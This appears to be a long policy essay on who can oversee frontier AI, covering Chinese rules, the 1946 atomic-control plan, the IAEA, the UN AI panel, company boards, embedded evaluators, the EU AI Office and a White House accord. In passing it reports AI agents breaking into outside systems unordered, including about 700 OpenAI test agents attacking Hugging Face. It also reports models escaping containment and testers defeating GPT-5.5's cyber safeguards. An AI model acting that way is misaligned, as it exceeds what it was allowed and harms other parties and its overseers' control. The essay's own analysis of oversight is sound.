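China already has a general requirement that chatbots get official clearance before public release, and no American regulator has an equivalent. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering one must pass a security assessment and register its model with the Cyberspace Administration, which answers to a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. Other ministries promote the AI industry, and the party's leadership settles disputes among these agencies.

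A Chinese technical standard published in 2024 requires developers to write one set of questions that their model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Supporters of expert regulation want fixed thresholds like these, but this one mainly protects the Communist Party, since much of the forbidden content is political. The rules also cover only services offered to the public in China, so they do not apply to developers who are doing research or offering a model only to users abroad.

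The Chinese Communist Party can stop a powerful company. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments firm Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in public. Elected governments can also act abruptly, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026. But the party's leaders are also free to exempt a company whenever they want its product.

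Chinese scientists have access to these leaders. In April 2025 the AI researcher Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo at a session where Xi called for systems to warn of AI's risks and respond to emergencies. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner in Beijing, joined Yoshua Bengio in 2024 in calling for limits such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. No such scientist is known to have stopped a model that the leadership wanted. A scientist who disagreed with the party could not appeal to a court, an opposition party or a free newspaper.

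Leaders who listen closely to experts can also go wrong if nobody may contradict those experts. Around 1980 Song Jian, a missile scientist, used equations from his own field to project that China's population could exceed four billion within a century. Susan Greenhalgh shows in *Just One Child* (2008) how his figures helped persuade leaders to limit most couples to one child. Birth rates had already fallen by about half in the previous decade. Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a party school, argued for two children per couple, but leaders let him test this only in a local experiment. The one-child policy lasted until 2015. Some demographers think the leaders would have chosen it without Song, so Greenhalgh may give him too much of the blame.

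### The limits of national experts

Even a perfect expert regulator could not stop a developer in another country, so giving experts power in one country achieves less when a foreign rival may release an equally dangerous model.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two governments agree to stop training models above a certain size. Each gets 5 if both comply. A government that cheats gets 8 if the other doesn't discover it, but only 1 if the other does, because the other then resumes training and imposes sanctions. If p is the chance of discovery, cheating is worth 8(1 − p) + p = 8 − 7p on average. Complying is better only if p is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

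Domestic expert panels don't raise p unless foreigners can trust their reports. That trust requires inspectors who don't work for the state, so a ruler who dismisses his own experts when they become inconvenient would have to admit inspectors he can't remove. The most ambitious attempt to set up an international inspection body dealt with nuclear weapons, and Dahl later weighed the case for guardianship on the same subject.

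### The atomic authority of 1946

In January 1946, five months after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the new United Nations created a commission to plan the control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the US under-secretary of state, led a committee to prepare the American position. He relied on five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three business executives.

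The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the government published in March, rejected a system based on inspection alone. The consultants argued that if countries ran their own plants, inspectors would have to guess at the purpose of everything they saw, and few good scientists would want to work as policemen. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made plutonium or enriched uranium, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives.

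Countries could still use radioactive isotopes in medicine and run small research reactors under licence. The authority would move the line between safe and dangerous work as science advanced, and it would do its own research so that its staff knew enough to decide where the line should be. Its plants would be spread among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, everyone would know, and other countries would have time to respond before that government had many bombs.

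This would have given experts far more power than any current plan for AI. The closest equivalent would be a single international laboratory with a monopoly on training frontier models. The consultants' point about knowledge applies to AI too, since a regulator that never builds advanced models may not recognise a dangerous one.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch loosened its provisions on owning mines and added "condign punishment" for violators. He also insisted that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect a country from that punishment. Acheson and Lilienthal thought this would make Soviet agreement even less likely, but Baruch replied in effect that a ban without penalties was worthless.

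Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for an international atomic authority to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The authority would take over in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. At the end of December ten members of the commission voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going any further.

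The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse. Foreign officials would have surveyed its mines and could have decided how much nuclear power it built, in a country that kept even its maps secret. The United States and its allies could expect a majority on the authority. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and give up its own programme early in the process, while the Americans still had bombs. Even after the United States gave up its bombs, its scientists would still have known how to make more.

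Historians disagree about how much the American terms mattered. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take the risks an agreement required, and that the Baruch Plan let the United States keep its atomic monopoly until the last stage. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) describes how Baruch and others hoped to gain from that monopoly. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 not to "throw away our gun" while the rest of the world could still arm. That month the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll, and on 1 August Truman signed a law that stopped Americans from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain.

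Holloway, who used Soviet sources that became available later, doubts that better terms would have changed the result, because Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 and was determined to have a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Both accounts can be right, since the American terms gave Stalin good reasons to refuse, but he would probably have refused better terms too.

### Forty scientists at the United Nations

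The UN's current expert body on AI has almost none of the powers that Oppenheimer and Lilienthal wanted. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

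The panel gives no orders. It publishes an annual report and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects, with less review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual comparison, takes six or seven years to produce each round of reports, which is far too slow for AI but leaves time for a much more thorough review. According to the United Nations (2026), the AI panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 warning that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing abilities, and its first full report is due in 2027.

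Jason Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) questioned the panel's independence from states and companies in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a week after that report came out. The panel's named funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from a technology fortune. The preliminary report does not state the amounts or conditions of the funding, or include declarations of the members' interests. The panel's secretariat is part of a UN office that has its own policy aims. Tucker and his co-authors say that the public therefore has to take the members' independence on trust, though none of this is evidence of capture.

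The critics have a stronger complaint about evidence. The panel warns that developers often assess their own systems, but it bases many of its claims about AI's abilities on developers' results. It also presents a broad consensus and notes only that no member endorses every point. Given how widely AI experts disagree about catastrophe, readers would learn more from seeing where the 40 members differ. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea.

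Governments have some influence over any such body. They approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, but it isn't clear whether they will be able to do the same with the AI panel's conclusions. For now this matters less than it would for a regulator. If a later treaty used the panel's findings to decide when a model is too dangerous, every government with an AI industry would care a great deal about who its 40 members were.

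### A call for an agency, and a refusal

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to consider creating an international body that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and convene governments when AI models reach certain levels of ability. Twenty-two leaders signed at first, from 20 countries and the European Commission, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Two signatories, Kazakhstan and the Emirates, are autocracies, so not all authoritarian rulers reject the idea. But neither country has a leading frontier developer that the body might restrain.

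The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). All four hold vetoes in the UN Security Council. The text creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Stubb would also prefer something like the IAEA within the UN. But, clearly with Washington in mind, he told Politico that the options should stay open so that nobody rejects the plan just because of the UN, as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports in Romanian.

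Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks the plan could do harm by delaying action. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws against AI developers now. He is right about the delay, since the IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years after Baruch's speech, and had little power to inspect anyone until the 1970s. But enforcing European and American law would do nothing about a model trained in China.

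The United States, a democracy, has refused international authority over AI more firmly than any other country. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a fairly mild declaration that China signed. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to exert central control over AI. American officials called the UN's scientific panel an overreach, even though it can only write reports.

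There are respectable reasons for the American position. A body in which every UN member had an equal vote would give dictatorships a say over American companies, and a slow-moving body could block useful products for years. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that one speaker at a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026 admitted that agreement among the 193 members was "almost impossible". But the United States also has the most to give up because it is ahead, and its position protects that lead, as it did in 1946.

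China's foreign ministry said again in September that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. This position places little constraint on Beijing at present, because no UN body can inspect a Chinese data centre. Whether China let foreign evaluators examine an unreleased Chinese model would be a better test of its sincerity.

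Currently, the governments of the countries where developers are based make the decisions. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) cites the American government's choice in June to restore Anthropic's most capable model to about a hundred American institutions first. People elsewhere had no say, although such a model can find flaws in software they use too. Altman's proposed forum would build on these governments' control.

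### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have preferred to deal with each other directly. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the first round took place that month under the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that officials scheduled the next for 27 November. Scientists may advise the two sides, but officials responsible for economic policy lead both, and the two countries have prepared for the dialogue through their trade talks.

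The channel could still be valuable. OpenAI's agents have broken into outside computer systems without anyone ordering them to. If one country's agents broke into the other's power grid, the second country's government might think the attack was deliberate. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu says much depends on how the two sides define an incident and who answers at each end. A Chinese account of the agenda, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists which events to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

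Trump and Xi held a further summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. No announced procedure lets either side check whether the other is keeping such a promise.

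Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Sharing methods would be a modest but useful step, because an inspection agency would need both sides to accept the same tests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

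### When rivals let inspectors in

Nuclear history after 1946 is more encouraging. Countries without nuclear weapons promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to build them and to let the IAEA check. About 190 countries, including many dictatorships, belong to the treaty. They accepted inspectors because they wanted help with nuclear power and assurance about their neighbours, and sometimes because a superpower insisted.

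The agency's main task is to account for nuclear material. A government declares what it has, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. For plutonium, the agency works in units of 8 kilograms, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. If that much goes missing in a form ready for use, the agency aims to find out within about a month.

The Soviet Union was still a one-party state when it eventually agreed to inspections. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and remove American missiles that could reach his territory within minutes, and he could get neither without letting inspectors in.

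An autocrat will sometimes admit experts he can't dismiss, but he and his rivals have accepted a much weaker authority than the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed. The International Atomic Energy Agency does not own nuclear plants and can't order a government to shut one down. If it finds a violation, it reports to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. The five recognised nuclear powers, three of which are democracies, choose which of their own sites to open to the agency.

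The safeguards have also failed. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and its full extent became known only after Iraq lost a war in 1991. Governments then agreed on stronger inspection rules, but countries can decline them. Still, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than many experts feared in the 1960s, and inspection is probably part of the reason, along with alliances and the cost of a bomb.

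An AI agency could imitate some of this. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that consume as much electricity as a city, so inspectors could count the chips and check how they were being used. A finished model would be much harder to track because, unlike plutonium, it is a file that anyone with access can copy. Inspections might also reveal commercial and military secrets, which was one of Stalin's objections to the atomic authority.

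Governments can also leave such an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and first tested a bomb almost four years later, which gave other governments time to negotiate, though the negotiations failed. A country that left an AI agreement and still had its chips and electricity supply could start a new training run the same week.

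## Expert bodies that already have a say over AI

Outside specialists already test frontier models, and a few bodies can stop a release. Neither arrangement required a treaty or a new American law. How much these bodies matter depends on who chooses their members, who can remove them, what the bodies can order, and what happened when they used their power. The oldest belong to the frontier developers, and one such body has already lost a dispute with its company's chief executive.

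### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a business. Its directors chose their own successors and had a duty to the charity's mission of making sure that AGI benefits humanity. Investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

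Four of the six directors had voted for the dismissal, and Altman was one of the other two. The four had the legal right to dismiss him but very little support, partly because they gave the staff almost no examples of what he had done wrong. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal. By 22 November the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

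The employees had money at stake as well as loyalty. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal looked unlikely to go ahead without Altman. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board had removed him because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. The staff might have reacted differently if the directors had stopped a dangerous model and published the test results.

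Still, the directors' formal power gave them little control once the staff could leave together for Microsoft, which had plenty of money and computers. A government regulator would have been in a stronger position, because its order would have applied at Microsoft too.

### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the change, has been tracking. OpenAI's charity still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the charity's board can require changes to a model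 or halt its release.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice. He said that its requests for more data had held up other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. There is less evidence that most of the other bodies have power in practice, but the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Management may have accepted the delays because they caused the company little trouble.

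The committee is not very independent of the company. As of September 2026, every member of the charity's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Under the concessions, OpenAI must add a second director who sits only on the charity's board, and must do so within a year of the restructuring. It had not named one by then. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff.

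Lack of information may be a bigger problem for the safety committee than lack of formal power. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's own responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee knew of the earlier warning signs. Even with the power to halt a release, a committee can do little about a danger that arises during internal testing if staff don't report it.

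In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta and his counterpart in Delaware are both elected, so OpenAI's expert committee has much of its present power because elected politicians insisted on it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

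Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five outsiders with no financial interest in the company, chooses some of its directors. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, made his career in global health. The original trustees of 2023 included the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 to work at the US government's AI institute. Later appointees include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Under rules Anthropic published in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

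Anthropic described the trust's powers in the papers it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The trust holds a single special share that it can't sell and that pays it nothing. The share lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, but it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

The trust needs a board committee's consent to secure that majority. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors outright. Other shareholders elect another three, and Anthropic's seven co-founders control those seats because they hold 50.1 per cent of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Its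 members will include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Suppose the trustees wanted a new chief executive because the present one was about to release a dangerous model. Their three directors would need one more vote. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trust would need the founders' agreement to replace that director.

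Others can also change the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The new filing, as thezvi reads it, allows the founders and employees together to overrule the trust by vote. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, had to threaten to resign to defeat their board. The trust should gain influence once most of the founders have left, because their special voting share will then disappear.

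So far the trust is publicly known to have used its power only to appoint directors, such as the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, and not to remove a director or hold back a model. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former official in Trump's White House. Both have useful experience, but neither is an AI specialist. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told HeadTopics that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

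### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, with the Hugging Face attack still in the news, Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies said the evaluators would control their own findings. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators published because they were worried about trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports.

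The terms Anthropic published on 15 October were fairly generous to METR. Six of METR's staff got company computers, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

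METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a risk report the company produced in February 2026, and says the reviewers did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion".

Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should do this job while doing other significant business with the same developer.

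Like the Wharton professors, Anthropic compares its scheme with bank supervision, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. But bank examiners work for the state, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and they are a good deal narrower. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through the terms:

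- Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader study.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
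- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal messaging system, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The evaluators do not have the access Altman promised in September, though OpenAI's point is reasonable for a pilot.

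Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the firings might still discourage other OpenAI employees from talking to evaluators.

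### Government testers without a veto

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) don't depend on AI developers for money. They began as "safety" institutes in 2023 and 2024, and their governments have since renamed them. The British institute belongs to the science and technology ministry and CAISI to the Commerce Department. Officials appoint the staff, and ministers in Britain or the commerce secretary in the US can replace the leaders. Developers let both institutes test models before release, but neither institute can stop a release.

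In a case from April 2026, the British institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the most capable model it had tried on individual hacking tasks. In six hours, its specialists found a way round all the safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. The institute could not properly check the final version, but OpenAI released the model anyway, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

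The fix may well have worked. The institute's first test had already led OpenAI to change the safeguards. OpenAI also says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that results from the American and British institutes inform its own reviews of models. Testers without a veto can therefore influence a developer that wants to listen, but the developer decides when there has been enough testing.

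The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 likewise came from political appointees and not from the department's testers.

A veto would also be only as reliable as the tests used to justify it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results carry over to other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as they expand from a single model to many agents working together. In the July case at OpenAI, many agents were working together.

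### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to giving unelected officials binding power over AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

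The 60 members of the scientific panel that advises the office serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the lead scientific adviser. The panel can't give orders, but the AI Act gives it a formal way to start an investigation:

1. The panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert", with its reasons for suspecting that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs under the Act's stricter rules.
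2. The Commission may demand documents and other information from the developer.
3. It may then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.
4. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission may require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can discuss this with the developer first and make the developer's promises binding.
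5. If the developer refuses, the Commission may fine it, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The experts control only the first step. The commissioners decide every later one, and they aren't required to act. Member states nominate the commissioners, and the European Parliament approves them and can force them all out together. The AI Office's officials have stronger job security than the heads of an American regulator, but they can't fine anyone on their own authority.

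The office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests went to developers the Commission did not name and concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

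The panel then held a special meeting on 9 October and helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed since. The panel met again on 23 November to plan its work on cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission has not announced a qualified alert, a fine or the withdrawal of a model.

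Four months is too short to call this timid. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit evaluating models has only 36 staff to deal with the largest American developers. The unit also faces pressure from Washington. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, said that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

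### The White House accord

The American government chose a voluntary arrangement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, hire an external auditor to assess it, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these promises into law.

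On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and used to work at Andreessen's investment firm. They report to Trump and Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. All four are political appointees of the president, so the force is not an expert body in the usual sense.

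The force had 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. At its first meeting, it asked the president's council of science advisers to examine cyberattacks and infrastructure, biological risks, and control over models. Clayton said the group had also agreed on a way to make sure the accord was carried out, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative website RedState. But nothing the White House released when it announced the force gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted, and a company that broke its promise would apparently break no law.

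On 3 December members of the force met the companies and set the dates listed in CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process to keep its models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance.

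Outsiders can at least check these promises, since they can see whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. They will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good, because the company chooses and hires its own auditor.

### What an independent audit requires

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had described the problem before the accord, in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check by outsiders of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and who makes its safety decisions. A test of a finished model would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before any release.

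Their conditions for independence are stricter than anything in the accord:

- A lead auditor should own no shares in the developer, and everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs.
- An audit firm shouldn't depend heavily on one client or sell consulting to the companies it audits.
- Staff should wait for a period before they move between auditing and the industry, in either direction.
- Contracts should have standard terms, so that a developer can't look for the most convenient auditor.
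- Payment must never depend on the findings.

Brundage and colleagues don't think the last rule is enough by itself. An auditor who wants another contract next year still has a reason to please the client, and letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, the same deadline the accord gives companies for hiring auditors in the old way. The random assignment and common pool used in Gujarat are one alternative.

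Some of these conditions are hard to meet in such a small industry. Other professions often treat a client as too important if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. If an audit firm's only clients were the accord's six signatories, all paying equal fees, each would provide almost 17 per cent. Because so few people are qualified, Brundage and colleagues would let developers' recent employees do narrow technical jobs on an audit but not lead it.

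They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the board Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of American public companies. Without such a body, the public has to judge an auditor by its reputation, and few auditors of frontier AI have had time to build one.

The paper grades audits on four levels by how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. The first level is the best current practice, and the second is the goal for leading developers. Nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two, including the one that could rule out serious deception by the company. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if developers followed the paper's advice. That is a reason to read their estimate of demand with care, though their proposed rules would also make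 auditors' work harder.

### Power and independence

| Body | Who chooses its members | Who can remove them | What it can order | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Existing directors | The directors | Dismissal of the chief executive | It dismissed Altman, who returned within days |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The charity's board | The charity's board | Changes to a model or a halt to its release | Two formal delays, with no details public |
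| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees | The trustees, by not re-electing them | Nothing directly; it elects directors | Appointments, but no known clash with management |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by agreement | The developer, by ending the agreement | Nothing | Some may publish without approval |
| British and American institutes | Government officials | The government | Nothing | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before a full retest |
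| EU AI Office and panel | The Commission | The Commission, within EU staff rules for officials | The Commission can restrict a model or impose a fine | Requests for information |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | The president | No announced power over models | Deadlines for voluntary promises |

The bodies most financially independent of the developers tend to have the least power to stop a model. METR can publish an unwelcome finding about Anthropic, and the British institute can find a flaw in OpenAI's safeguards, but neither can make the developer wait. Those who can order a halt are usually close to the company, like most of OpenAI's directors, or answer to politicians, like the Commerce Department and the European Commission.

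Models of delegation predict this, since companies and governments don't like to give a veto to people whose aims may differ from their own. But seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and OpenAI's board in 2023 doesn't fit the pattern, because it was independent of the investors and could dismiss the chief executive. Other companies may have learned from its defeat to control their experts more tightly, or the defeat may only show that directors should explain their reasons when they fire a popular chief executive.

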